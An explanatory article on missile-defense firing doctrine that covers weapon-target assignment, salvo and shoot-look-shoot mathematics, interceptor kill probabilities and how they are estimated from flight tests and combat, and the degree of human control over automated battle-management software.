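# Automated weapon-target assignment and interceptor firing doctrine

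## What happens between detecting a missile and firing at it

Missile defense uses missiles called interceptors to destroy incoming missiles, rockets, drones or aircraft. Interceptors are expensive and few, they sometimes miss, and attackers often send many missiles at once. A defender must therefore decide which incoming objects to shoot at, how many interceptors to fire at each, and whether to see the result of one shot before taking the next. Weapon-target assignment is the mathematical problem of dividing weapons among targets to minimize the expected surviving threat. Firing doctrine is the set of rules, written in advance, for how many interceptors to fire at each kind of threat and in what order. Crews apply both through battle-management software, which ranks threats, proposes or makes assignments, and schedules launches.

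A *threat* is an incoming object that the defense may engage. An *engagement* lasts from the decision to fire at one threat until the defense judges it destroyed or it gets through. The *kill probability*, p, is the chance that one interceptor destroys the threat it is fired at. A *salvo* is two or more interceptors fired at one threat before the result of the first is known. *Shoot-look-shoot* means firing, observing the result, and firing again only if the threat appears to have survived. The "look" is *kill assessment*, in which the defense uses sensors and software to judge whether the threat is destroyed. A *leaker* is a threat that gets past every interceptor fired at it, or that the defense never engages.

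Real values of p are classified or disputed, and p can be much lower in combat than expected. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) reported that designers apparently expected 0.80 to 0.85 from new interceptors, while Patriot interceptors in the 1991 Gulf War had apparently achieved 0.09 to 0.25, possibly less. The probabilities in all worked examples are therefore illustrative.

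### The systems and the time they have

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and coasts the rest of the way. The U.S. Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019) divides the flight into a boost phase, usually shorter than 300 seconds; a midcourse phase in space, which can last 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile; and a terminal phase of 60 to 120 seconds, when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere.

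Shorter-range missiles leave far less time. If we ignore air drag and the length of the burn, a missile that flies a distance R on the most efficient path is in the air for about √(2R/g) seconds and arrives at a speed of about √(gR), where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. For R = 600 km, the flight lasts about 350 seconds and the missile arrives at 2.4 km per second, so the last 100 km take some 40 seconds. The times for Patriot and Iron Dome below come from these formulas, and the other times are equally rough.

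| System | Threats it meets | Rough time available |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot (US Army) | Aircraft, cruise missiles, and shorter-range ballistic missiles near the end of their flight | About 40 seconds for the last 100 km of a 600 km missile |
| THAAD, Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (US Army) | Ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere and just above it | A few minutes |
| Aegis (US Navy ships), firing Standard Missiles | Aircraft and cruise missiles; with some Standard Missile types, ballistic missiles too | About 80 seconds for a cruise missile that crosses the horizon 25 km away at 300 metres per second; minutes for a ballistic missile |
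| Ground-based Midcourse Defense (US) | Intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles heading for the United States, in space | Up to 30 minutes of midcourse flight |
| Iron Dome (Israel) | Short-range rockets and artillery shells | About 45 seconds for a 10 km rocket, 90 for a 40 km one |

### One missile, from launch to kill assessment

When an intercontinental missile rises toward the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust, usually before any other sensor detects the missile. A ground station uses the signal to calculate the launch point, the launch time and a first estimate of where the missile will land, and sends these to the midcourse system's fire-control software. Two five-person crews, one in Colorado and one in Alaska, receive the alert. Once the software computes that the missile threatens the defended area, it puts the whole system on alert. The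 crews can also do this manually, but nothing needs their approval at this stage.

Radars on land and on Aegis ships then begin tracking the missile. The software uses their measurements to compute a state vector, six numbers that give the missile's position and velocity in three dimensions, and uses this vector to point more radars at it. After burnout, only gravity, drag and wind act on the missile, so these six numbers largely determine the rest of its path, including the point of impact. The prediction is much less reliable if the warhead can manoeuvre.

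Classification is harder because a missile may release decoys, and its spent booster may break into fragments that travel with the warhead. The U.S. Army's *Theater High Altitude Area Defense System*, a manual chapter from before THAAD entered service, describes a radar that sorts objects into aircraft-like threats, ballistic missiles and everything else, then matches each ballistic missile to a known type. Patriot also has to deal with friendly aircraft, so it adds a label of unknown, friendly or hostile, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*.

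In Wilkening's model, the defense treats an object as a warhead when its signature passes a threshold. If W warheads and D decoys arrive, the expected number of objects to shoot at is

N = aW + bD,

where a is the chance that a warhead passes the threshold and b the chance that a decoy does. Take 4 warheads and 10 decoys, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.30. Then N = 3.8 + 3.0 = 6.8. Lowering the threshold might raise a to 0.99 and b to 0.60, which gives N = 3.96 + 6.0, or about 10. The defense now has three more objects to shoot at, and in return the expected number of warheads that it mistakes for decoys falls from 0.20 to 0.04. Against nuclear warheads that could be a good trade, if the interceptors exist. The threshold looks like a sensor setting, but it also determines how fast the stock runs down.

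Next the software compares the predicted impact point with what the defense is supposed to protect. People make much of the judgment in this step before the attack. Commanders nominate places worth protecting, and the joint force commander approves a ranked critical asset list, according to the U.S. Army's 2020 manual on air and missile defense. During the attack, THAAD's software works out which missiles threaten which assets and how many are heading for each, but only for tracks mature enough to make the pairing meaningful. Iron Dome is the best-known system that uses the predicted impact point to save interceptors, because its crews can ignore a rocket headed for an empty field. In the midcourse system, the crews check the software's assessment and decide whether the event meets the engagement criteria.

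If it does, the crew asks for permission to fire. A designated weapons release authority grants it for each threat individually, and two crew members at the same site must then enter the change, one to initiate and one to confirm. By this time the software has long been building a firing solution. A plan loaded in advance sets the minimum number of interceptors for the threat, and the crew checks that number against the commander's intent and may change it. Even in this system, which has the most time to spare, crews start from a computed answer and step in where they disagree with it. The U.S. Army calls this management by exception. According to its manual, the fire-control system "was designed to operate autonomously", and the Army added the procedure to keep people in control.

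Shortly before launch, the software sends instructions to the radars, the communication stations and the chosen interceptor. Even with enough data to fire, the software may wait for a more precise track if a later launch could still reach the missile. Until the crew changes the status from "weapons hold" to "weapons free", no firing instructions reach the launch equipment, so no interceptor can leave its silo. People have less control after launch. An order to cease fire stops further shots at that threat but lets interceptors already in flight continue. An emergency order to hold fire also applies to those in flight, if there is a technical means of stopping them.

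In space the booster releases a kill vehicle, which checks its position against the stars and receives two target updates from the ground. The kill vehicle then uses its own sensors and algorithms to pick out the warhead from the objects around it, without anyone on the ground taking part, and steers into a collision.

Kill assessment determines whether an engagement ends or continues. For THAAD, the radar observes the intercept and the software classifies the result. After a clear miss, the software re-engages immediately if enough time and space remain for another intercept. If the result is uncertain, it identifies the object again and returns to threat ranking and assignment. Assessment is less assured in midcourse defense. According to the U.S. Army's midcourse manual, a sea-based radar may provide a hit assessment if tasked to do so. The Army also warns there that several launches at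 once may not allow repeated assessments and new decisions to fire.

A failure early in this chain costs more than a miss at the end. Wilkening separates the kill probability of a shot from the chance that the defense gets a proper shot at all, which is the product of three terms:

P(track) = P(detected and tracked) × P(classified as a warhead) × P(command system works).

With illustrative values of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, their product is 0.94. About six threats in a hundred then get through, however many interceptors the doctrine allows for each, because the same fault makes every shot at that threat fail.

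### How many shots, and which interceptor

Two decisions in this sequence are easily confused: how many shots to fire at each threat, and which interceptor, from which launcher, to assign to it.

In a simple example, three missiles are approaching two launchers with three interceptors each, and the doctrine is to fire two interceptors at each missile. The northern launcher can reach missiles 1 and 2, and the southern one can reach missiles 2 and 3. If the northern launcher fires both shots at missile 2, it has only one left for missile 1, and the southern launcher's spare interceptor cannot reach that missile. If each launcher instead fires one shot at missile 2, all three missiles get two shots. Only the pairing of launchers and missiles has changed. No pairing could satisfy a doctrine of four shots per missile, because that would require twelve interceptors and there are only six.

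Part of the confusion arises because the mathematics usually settles targets and shot counts together. *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* (Kline, 2018) describes the basic static version, with a known number of missiles, a finite number of interceptors and a single engagement. A solution assigns interceptors to missiles, and counting the assignments gives the number of shots at each missile. The solution does not specify the order of firing or whether any missile survives.

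Working systems tend to decide first how many interceptors to fire and then which launcher engages which target. THAAD's software determines how many chances to fire the geometry allows. It uses this and the number of missiles allotted under the defense objectives to select a method of fire, which is shoot-look-shoot wherever feasible. It then compares combinations of launcher and target to find good intercept points and a schedule that does not overload the radar, and it repeats the whole process at fixed intervals or when something changes. In the midcourse system, the preloaded plan supplies the minimum number of interceptors, and the planning software works out the firing solution. A reviewer of either system should ask about the number and the pairing separately, because people largely fix the number in advance, subject to what the geometry permits, while software mostly computes the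 pairing during the attack.

### Why software came to do this

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the automation of American air defense to the massed kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and says the threat of atomic air attack on the American homeland then sped it up. The kamikazes came in such numbers that defenders struggled to keep up, while a single atomic bomber that got through could destroy a city.

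The first large system for this work was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which directed the air defense of the continental United States from the late 1950s. Its computers turned reports from radars around the country's edge into tracks and showed operators which defenses were in range of each one. The operators then ordered the engagement. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units, without a person in between. In 1956, the Navy began work on a smaller, similar system for its task forces, the Naval Tactical Data System.

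Smaller, cheaper computers made it possible to apply the idea in individual weapons. Patriot and Aegis arrived in the 1980s with automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. In automatic mode, the software launches under preset rules unless a person stops it, while in semi-automatic mode a person must approve each launch. An early U.S. Army manual described Patriot as the Army's first fully automated, software-driven air-defense weapon and gave a battalion up to 192 ready missiles, chiefly to deal with large numbers of aircraft. Upgrades in 1988 and 1990 added a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, which left much less time to respond. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, posted online in 2016 but written while Patriot still worked alongside the older Hawk missile, called for fighting ballistic missiles in automatic mode because the operator's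 time to decide is "very limited".

Speed is a strong reason to automate when a missile covers the last 100 km in 40 seconds. It is a weaker reason when the missile coasts for half an hour, because a midcourse defense system then leaves time for a person to authorize each engagement. But crews could hardly combine data from radars thousands of kilometres apart and compute an intercept in space by hand.

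A person setting firing doctrine has to choose, roughly in this order:

1. how many interceptors to fire at one missile;
2. whether to fire them together or wait for kill assessment between shots;
3. how to divide interceptors among many missiles when there are too few to go round;
4. which method of computing that division is good enough in the seconds available;
5. how many interceptors to keep back for later attacks;
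6. which rules to load in advance, and in which mode to run the software;
7. how crews are to supervise automatic fire and recognise its errors;
8. how much of each engagement to leave to a person's judgment at the time.

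## Choosing how many interceptors to fire at one missile

An interceptor with kill probability p misses with probability 1 − p. Two interceptors both miss with probability (1 − p)², provided that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. On the same condition, n interceptors all miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so a salvo of n kills the missile with probability

K = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.8, for example, the missile gets through 20% of the time against one interceptor, 4% against two, 0.8% against three and 0.16% against four. Each extra interceptor removes four-fifths of the remaining risk, so each one reduces it by less than the one before. The fourth costs as much as the first but reduces the risk by less than one percentage point.

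To find how many shots a chosen K requires, solve for n and round up:

n = ln(1 − K) / ln(1 − p).

The number of interceptors to fire depends heavily on the planner's estimate of p, the probability that a single interceptor kills the missile. A 99% chance of a kill takes three shots at p = 0.8, seven at p = 0.5 and thirteen at p = 0.3.

### Stopping every missile in an attack

Two shots at p = 0.8 stop a single missile 96% of the time, which sounds comfortable until ten missiles arrive. Wilkening wrote his model with nuclear, chemical and biological warheads in mind, so he started from a required chance that none gets through. If W missiles arrive and the defense stops each one independently with probability K, then

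P(no leaker) = K^W.

For ten missiles the formula gives:

| Shots at each missile | Interceptors used | Chance of no leaker, p = 0.8 | Chance of no leaker, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20 | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 30 | 92% | 52% |
| 4 | 40 | 98% | 77% |

This is a demanding standard. With two shots at each missile and p = 0.8, only 0.4 missiles get through on average. A commander might accept that when protecting a large air base from conventional warheads, but probably not when protecting a city from nuclear ones.

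Wilkening's full version includes P(track), the chance that the defense gets a proper shot at all. The number of shots per missile is then

n = ln(1 − P(no leaker)^(1/W) / P(track)) / ln(1 − p).

To have an 80% chance of stopping all ten missiles, the defense must stop each one with probability 0.8^(1/10), or 0.978. With perfect tracking and p = 0.8, n is 2.37, which rounds up to three shots per missile, or 30 interceptors. Wilkening also allows a mixture, and 26 interceptors are enough if six missiles get three shots and four get two. If P(track) is 0.985, n rises to 3.07, and three shots per missile give a 79% chance of stopping all ten. Adding a fourth shot at two of the missiles raises this above 80% with 32 interceptors in total, whereas firing the same number at every missile would take 40. If P(track) is below 0.978, no number of interceptors is enough.

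Wilkening treats four shots per target as a reasonable upper limit. The command system has to track every interceptor in flight, and the seeker on a later interceptor may mistake an earlier one for the target. A commander who expects further attacks will also want to keep some interceptors in reserve. With four shots per missile and P(track) at 0.985, the ten-missile case requires a p of about 0.70. With only 20 interceptors, or two per missile, it requires about 0.92.

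All these totals assume that the defense shoots only at warheads. In what Wilkening calls barrage fire, the defense fires the full salvo at every object that its sensors cannot rule out as a warhead. If two good decoys accompany each of ten warheads, the defense must shoot at 30 objects, and even 100 interceptors allow an average of only 3.3 shots at each.

### Four interceptors per missile in the US homeland system

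The Pentagon does not publish how many midcourse interceptors it would fire at a missile heading for the United States, but public statements suggest about four. According to Wilkening, the requirement in the 1990s was 95% confidence of destroying 95% of an attack, with four interceptors fired at each target. To meet that requirement against 20 warheads, each interceptor would need a probability p of slightly more than 0.6 of destroying its target.

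In December 2010 Lt. Gen. Patrick O'Reilly, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, answered a congressman's question about a single missile fired from Tehran at New York. He put the chance of intercepting it "well in the high 90s", and said an attacker would have to launch more than seven at once to lower that. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a post on the blog Mostly Missile Defense, inferred from this answer that the United States planned to fire four interceptors at each missile. The country had 30 interceptors at the time, enough to fire four at each of seven missiles but not eight. Firing five at each would cover only six missiles, and firing three would cover ten.

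The same post calculated the p that the agency must have assumed. If "high 90s" means a 97.5% chance of stopping one missile with four shots, p is about 0.6. If it means a 97.5% chance of stopping all seven, p has to be 0.75.

In October 2017 President Donald Trump said that American missiles could knock out an incoming missile 97% of the time, and that sending two would make sure of it, as Business Insider India reported. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang, whom Romeo Squared (2017) quotes, thought that he had taken a figure for the whole system as the figure for one interceptor. If 97% is the result of four shots, then

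(1 − p)^4 = 0.03, so 1 − p = 0.416 and p = 0.58.

Two shots at that p stop the missile 83% of the time. Panda and Narang used 0.57 and calculated that a better than 99% chance of stopping it would take six interceptors. A 2017 article on the Carnegie Endowment's site warned that a president who mistakenly believed each interceptor had a 97% chance of success might be tempted to strike North Korea first, expecting the defense to stop whatever missiles were left.

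The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* still lists 44 of these interceptors. At four per missile, the stock covers eleven missiles, if every interceptor is ready to fire and the commander keeps none in reserve. With a 97% chance of stopping each missile, the chance of stopping all eleven is 72%. If two convincing decoys accompany each warhead, the stock covers three missiles. According to the Atlantic Council, the Biden administration planned to add twenty interceptors from 2028. The resulting 64 would cover sixteen missiles without decoys.

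### The 2019 salvo test

For two decades the Missile Defense Agency tested these interceptors one at a time, even though defending the country depended on firing several. On 25 March 2019 it launched two from California, less than a minute apart, at a single target of intercontinental range. The first destroyed the re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead. The second detected no other re-entry vehicle in the debris and struck the "most lethal object" left (Missile Defense Agency, 2019). The *GMD test table*, which lists the programme's flight tests, describes this as an intended non-warhead object, possibly a decoy.

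The test showed that crews could run an engagement with two interceptors in flight and that a kill vehicle could pick out a particular object among the debris of an earlier hit. Lt. Gen. Samuel Greaves, the agency's director at the time, went further and told senators that an enemy could not succeed by launching junk to confuse the system.

Mostly Missile Defense's *What Did FTG-11 Actually Prove?* (2019) disputed this. The first interceptor had picked out the warhead, so the other objects must have looked different from it, whereas an attacker would try to make them look the same. Debris released on purpose would probably also differ from collision debris. A salvo is useful when the first interceptor fails, but here it did not, so the test provides no evidence on how likely a second interceptor is to hit after the first has missed.

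### When one cause defeats every shot

The salvo formula depends on the shots failing independently. Let c be the chance of a fault that defeats all of them together. The kill probability becomes

K = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^n).

With illustrative values of c = 0.05 and p = 0.8, one shot leaves a 24% chance that the missile gets through, two leave 8.8%, three 5.8% and four 5.2%. Without the shared fault, four shots would leave 0.16%, so a 5% chance of that fault makes the missile more than 30 times as likely to get through. A fifth or sixth interceptor would make almost no difference, because the chance of a miss cannot fall below 5%.

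Decoys are the most discussed shared cause of failure. Mostly Missile Defense works through a case with one disguised warhead, five decoys that look identical to it, and interceptors that destroy whatever they aim at 60% of the time. One interceptor must choose among six objects, so its chance of killing the warhead is 0.6/6, or 10%. Two have a combined chance of about 20%, since the first may have already destroyed a decoy. If later interceptors can also detect what earlier ones have destroyed, each shot adds ten percentage points, so four give 40%, whereas the salvo formula with p = 0.6 gives 97%.

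A wrong track sends every interceptor that relies on it to the wrong place. Wilkening also counts a faulty launcher as a shared cause of failure when it fires all the shots.

Design and manufacturing defects are harder to classify. A 2010 test failed because someone had left out a lockwire while building the kill vehicle, according to Mostly Missile Defense (2013). That mistake might affect one vehicle or a whole batch, while an error in the guidance design is present in every vehicle that uses it. The 2019 test used two versions of the kill vehicle. Mixing versions in a salvo gives some protection against a defect in one of them, but none against decoys or a bad track.

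Shared faults also differ in how many missiles they affect. Suppose that ten missiles arrive, the defense fires four interceptors at each, and c is again 0.05. If the fault is a wrong track that arises separately for each missile, the chance of no leaker falls from 98% to 59%. If it is a design defect in the whole stock, the chance falls only to 93%, but in most of the remaining cases the defect lets all ten missiles through. A planner who looks only at the chance of no leaker would rate the design defect as the smaller problem.

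An earlier shot can also change a later one's chance of hitting. Wilkening notes that a near miss may knock the target off course or alter its signature, and that a radar guiding many interceptors at once may guide each less well. His formula still works as an approximation if the planner replaces 1 − p with the geometric mean of the successive miss probabilities, but tests with single interceptors cannot provide estimates of those probabilities.

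### Estimating p from flight tests

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) reports 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts since 1999 for the midcourse system, but its table lists 11 successes in 19 tests. The two totals agree only if the 2019 salvo counts as two intercepts but one attempt. Counted consistently, the record is 11 of 19 tests or 12 of 20 interceptors. American Machinist's *US Missile Defense Reports Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) describes a success in December 2023 as the programme's 13th intercept, which brings the record to 13 of 21 interceptors.

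Ten of those tests, all up to February 2005, used prototypes quite different from the interceptors now in the silos. Five of the ten failed, including the last three, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016). Leaving them out raises the success rate but halves the sample. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for p for each count, using the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions from few trials. It includes THAAD for comparison.

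| Interceptors included | Hits | Rate | Plausible range of p | Leak after four independent shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midcourse system, all since 1999 | 13 of 21 | 62% | 41% to 79% | 12% to 0.2% |
| Midcourse system, operational type only | 8 of 11 | 73% | 43% to 90% | 10% to 0.01% |
| Midcourse system, since 2014 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% | 4% to 0 |
| THAAD, 2006 to August 2021 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 81% to 100% | 0.1% to 0 |

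A record of 13 hits in 21 attempts leaves the hit probability so uncertain that four shots might let through one missile in eight or one in five hundred. Five hits in a row still leave it uncertain, since an interceptor with a hit probability of 0.57 would manage that about 6% of the time. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side of 60% would take about 370 shots, and the *GMD test table* gives costs of $210 million to $269 million for recent tests.

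What counts as a failure or a hit is also debatable. In two of the prototype tests the interceptor never left the ground, once because of a software setting and once because a support arm did not retract. A crew would see such a failure immediately and might have time to launch another interceptor, whereas it would learn much later, if at all, that a kill vehicle had missed in space. In 2012 Mostly Missile Defense put the success rate of operational interceptors at 60% counting intercepts and 40% counting destroyed warheads. The 13 intercepts include the second hit in the 2019 test, although no warhead was left for it to destroy.

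The 97% claim implies a single-shot success rate of 0.58, which is very close to the rate in these tests. Officials may have put the test record into the salvo formula with n = 4. If so, their figure depends on a small sample and the assumption that the shots are independent. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists made a similar calculation in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*. She assumed for the sake of argument that p was 40% to 50%, which leaves a 6% to 13% chance that the warhead gets past four interceptors. She thought even that p was optimistic for a real attack, because the tests were scripted.

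The targets used in the tests support her doubts. Only the 2017 and 2019 tests used a target of intercontinental range. The target in December 2023 was an intermediate-range missile, though it carried countermeasures, according to The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*. The contractor Northrop Grumman called that flight the programme's last planned test. In fiscal year 2025, the midcourse system only simulated an intercept, using data from a new radar.

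*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a March 2026 chapter by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), says the system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. But it also says that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be realistic. Tests and simulations have covered few kinds of countermeasures and debris and few raid sizes. The agency stopped funding a simulation of the whole system that it had been developing, and DOT&E considers a full assessment impossible without one.

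*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a report by physicists for the American Physical Society (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), was harsher. It concluded that no American system had demonstrated that it could intercept even one warhead during a nuclear attack, according to slides by ACDIS (2026), a security programme at the University of Illinois. The two judgments are compatible because DOT&E refers to test targets, while the physicists considered an attack by an enemy trying to defeat the defense, which is the situation for which a planner needs p.

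### Estimating p from combat

Combat tests interceptors against a real enemy, but the outcomes are measured less accurately. Wilkening lists several success rates for Patriot against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Early claims after the war put the rate at 96%. The Army later claimed 40% over Israel and 70% over Saudi Arabia, counting a warhead knocked far enough off course as a success. It had high confidence that the warhead was destroyed in only 25% of intercepts. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found evidence for just 9%. The figures differ mostly because people counted different outcomes as successes and required different amounts of proof.

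Nyland (1996), in *The ABM Treaty and National Ballistic Missile Defense Opportunities*, compared developers' forecasts with experience in other kinds of air combat. Developers sometimes predicted a p above 0.8, but Army field personnel had told him that 0.3 for an air-defense system would exceed all expectations. Air-to-air missiles had achieved slightly more than 0.1 for the Americans in Vietnam and slightly more than 0.5 for the Israelis in 1973. These figures come from different weapons and do not apply directly to a modern interceptor, but they are a good reason to distrust a p that comes only from the interceptor's developer.

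Published combat results usually give the share of missiles stopped, which is K, not p. Israel, the United States and their allies intercepted 70% to 80% of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired in April and October 2024, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. A 75% interception rate implies a p of 0.75 if they fired one interceptor at each missile, but 0.50 if they fired two, so outsiders cannot work out p without knowing the number of shots. Even official testers may lack the data, as DOT&E says it has no access to the Army's records on Patriot. The many interceptors fired in 2025 and 2026 could improve estimates of p if the services recorded each shot separately.

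### Recognising a wrong p

Suppose the doctrine assumes p = 0.8 and prescribes two shots, but the true value is 0.5. The planner expects one missile in 25 to get through, when in fact one in four does. If p were 0.8, three or more of ten missiles would get through less than 1% of the time, so a single raid can be enough to show that something is wrong. Small raids are less informative because, even with p at 0.5, firing two shots at each of three missiles stops all three 42% of the time.

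If the estimated chance that an interceptor will hit is too low, the defense fires more interceptors than it needs to and runs out sooner. This error is harder to notice than an estimate that is too high, because the missiles keep being stopped. Firing in salvos hides the error, since an interceptor that arrives after the target is gone provides no evidence about whether it would have hit. Waiting for a result between shots saves interceptors and provides better data.

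A shared fault can be mistaken for a low p. In the earlier case, with p = 0.8 and a 5% chance that one cause defeats every shot, two-shot salvos let through 8.8% of the missiles. An analyst who assumes independence takes the square root of 0.088, gets a miss probability of 0.30 per shot, and concludes that p is 0.70. The analyst then expects four shots to cut the leak to 0.8%, but 5.2% of the missiles still get through. When extra interceptors help this much less than the formula predicts, the crew should check the tracks, the target classification and the interceptors' common parts before firing still more at each missile.

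## Choosing whether to wait for the result before firing again

A crew with three interceptors to use against one missile can fire them together, or hold some back until it knows whether the earlier ones have hit. If each has an illustrative kill probability of 0.7 and the shots are independent, the chance of a kill is 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973, either way. But firing all three together uses about twice as many interceptors on average as firing them one at a time and stopping after a hit.

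| Sequence | Average number fired |
|---|---|
| Three together | 3 |
| Two, then one if the missile survives | 2 + 0.09 × 1 = 2.09 |
| One, then two | 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 |
| One at a time | 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 |

The crew always fires the first salvo, but it fires a later one only if everything before it has missed. An interceptor moved to a later salvo therefore has a chance of staying in its launcher. If a salvo of x comes just before a salvo of y, moving one interceptor from the first to the second lowers the average whenever

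(1 − p)^(x−1) × (1 + yp) < 1.

Changing two-then-one into one-then-two gives 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, so the average falls by 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. Templin (2021) proved in *Optimizing VLS Firing Policy*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on ship defense, that the inequality holds whenever x is larger than y. The proof uses the fact that 1 + yp is at most (1 + p)^y, which means the left side is at most (1 − p²)^y. Therefore, no salvo should be smaller than the one before it. With four interceptors at p = 0.8, firing three and then one uses 3.01 on average, while firing one, one and then two uses 1.28.

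How small the first salvo should be depends on p and on the total. With two chances to fire and n interceptors in all, Wilkening shows that opening with a single shot is best as long as

n < 2 + 1/(1 − p).

If each interceptor has a kill probability of p = 0.7, firing one first and holding the rest for a second salvo uses the fewest interceptors on average for totals up to five. At p = 0.3, this holds only for totals up to three. With four interceptors at p = 0.3, firing two and then two more if needed uses 2.98 on average. Firing one and then three uses 3.10, because the first shot will probably miss and the other three will then be fired.

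Templin also studied longer sequences and found that, if planners could fire fractions of an interceptor, the best share for each salvo would depend on the required kill probability and the number of salvos, but not on p. For a required 99.6%, two salvos should take 29% and 71% of the interceptors, and three should take 16%, 26% and 58%. Rounding to whole interceptors makes the best split depend on p again. Templin also conjectured that above a certain p, every salvo except the last should be a single shot. Atkinson, Kress and Salmeron-Medrano (2021), in *VLS Missile Mix, Firing Policy, and Deterrence Against Red Salvos*, list this among the findings of the project that included the thesis, although Templin had not proved it. The two-salvo case of the conjecture follows from Wilkening's inequality.

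### Using what a hit saves

Against a single missile, waiting saves interceptors and leaves the chance of a kill unchanged. Against several, it can also improve the defense, because an interceptor that one missile did not need is free for another. Take two missiles, four interceptors and p = 0.7. Firing two at each in one salvo stops both missiles 0.91², or 83%, of the time. Suppose instead that the defense fires one at each, looks, and then fires the other two at whatever survives. The chance of stopping both is

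0.49 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.49 = 0.916.

The three terms represent the cases where both first shots hit, one hits, and neither hits. The defense also fires about three interceptors on average instead of four.

For larger raids, analysts work backwards from the last launch, a method called dynamic programming. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004), in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, review this work and give the recursion for identical interceptors and identical threats. Let G_n(s, t) be the best achievable chance that the defended site survives with s interceptors, t threats and n launches left. Then

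G_n(s, t) = max over x of the average of G_(n−1)(s − x, t − X),

where x is the number fired now and X is the random number of threats they kill. At the last launch the defense fires everything it has left, which makes sense only if it expects no further attack. At earlier launches it holds some back, though it still fires at least one at each surviving threat if it has enough. The two-missile example is G_2(4, 2), for a site that any leaker would destroy.

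An earlier paper, *Optimal Terminal Defense Tactics When Several Sequential Engagements are Possible* (Soland, 1987), used the same method for a different goal, minimizing the expected fraction of a target destroyed. In its model, the warheads arrive together and the defense knows how many there are. The best number of interceptors to fire depends on how many warheads, interceptors and engagements remain. According to Templin's summary of the result, the defense should spread its shots evenly over the threats.

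Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, found the same for a defense that fires a fixed number of shots in each round. Against identical threats, spreading shots evenly is best whether the commander wants to clear the attack quickly, clear it by a deadline or waste as few shots as possible. When there are two threats of unequal difficulty and the deadline is further off, the first round should concentrate more on the harder one. The model requires the defense to use its full capacity every round, so it can't be used to decide how small a first salvo should be.

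Interceptors of different types complicate the choice. Glazebrook and Washburn give an example with two threats, A and B. Interceptor 1 is certain to kill A and has a 0.9 chance against B, while interceptor 2 has a 0.9 chance against A and none against B. Taking the surest shot first, interceptor 1 at A, yields only one kill because interceptor 2 is useless against B. Firing interceptor 2 at A first, then interceptor 1 at B if A is dead or at A if it survived, yields an average of 1.81 kills.

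To be confident of having enough interceptors, a commander needs to load more than these averages. Against ten missiles at p = 0.7, one-then-two uses 16 interceptors on average, but the defense needs 20 to have enough in 95% of raids and 30 to be sure of having enough. Wilkening's formula uses the average number of survivors, and he notes that the full distribution would be more accurate.

### Whether there is time to look

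A second launch after a look is possible only if one whole cycle fits between the first and the last useful launch. The cycle consists of the interceptor's flight, the kill assessment, and the decision to fire again. If the cycle has a constant length,

number of launches = 1 + (window ÷ cycle, rounded down).

With a 60-second window and a 35-second cycle, the defense can launch twice, at 0 and 35 seconds. With a 70-second cycle it can launch only once, so shoot-look-shoot is impossible. Shortening the cycle slightly may not allow another launch. Cutting it from 35 seconds to 31 still allows only two launches, while cutting it to 30 allows a third at the end of the window.

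In practice the cycle gets shorter as the threat approaches, because each interceptor has less far to fly. Templin's ship model includes this. An interceptor of speed v, launched when a threat of speed u is at range R, meets it at range Rv/(u + v). The threat then comes uA closer during an assessment of A seconds, so the next launch takes place at range

Rv/(u + v) − uA.

In one of Templin's cases, a cruise missile flies at 0.274 km per second toward a ship armed with the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, a medium-range interceptor modelled as flying at 1.372 km per second. The crew can usefully launch the interceptor when the threat is between 43.2 and 12.0 km away. If they take 30 seconds to assess the result of each shot, they can launch when the threat is 43.2, 27.8 and 14.9 km away. With a 55-second assessment they can launch at 43.2 and 20.9 km, and with an 80-second assessment at 43.2 and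 14.1 km. Shortening the assessment from 80 seconds therefore allows a third launch only if it falls well below 55 seconds.

A ship has these opportunities only if something detects the missile early enough. Suppose the missile flies low and the ship's own radar first detects it at the horizon, 25 km away. If the crew fires at once and then takes 30 seconds to assess the result, there is just enough time for a second launch, with the missile 12.6 km away, but if the assessment takes 55 seconds, it is too late to launch again.

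Templin then searched for the sequences that used the fewest interceptors on average, with four types available. To reach a 96% kill probability, the best sequence was to fire one interceptor, check the result and fire another if the first missed. This used an average of 1.2 interceptors, whatever the assessment delay. For 99.96%, the best average was 1.44 interceptors with an 80-second delay and 1.25 with a 30-second delay. Removing the longest-range interceptor raised the average from 1.42 to 1.60 with a 55-second delay, because the best sequence then had two salvos instead of four. At long range that interceptor was less likely to hit than the Sea Sparrow, but it was still worth carrying because it allowed earlier launches.

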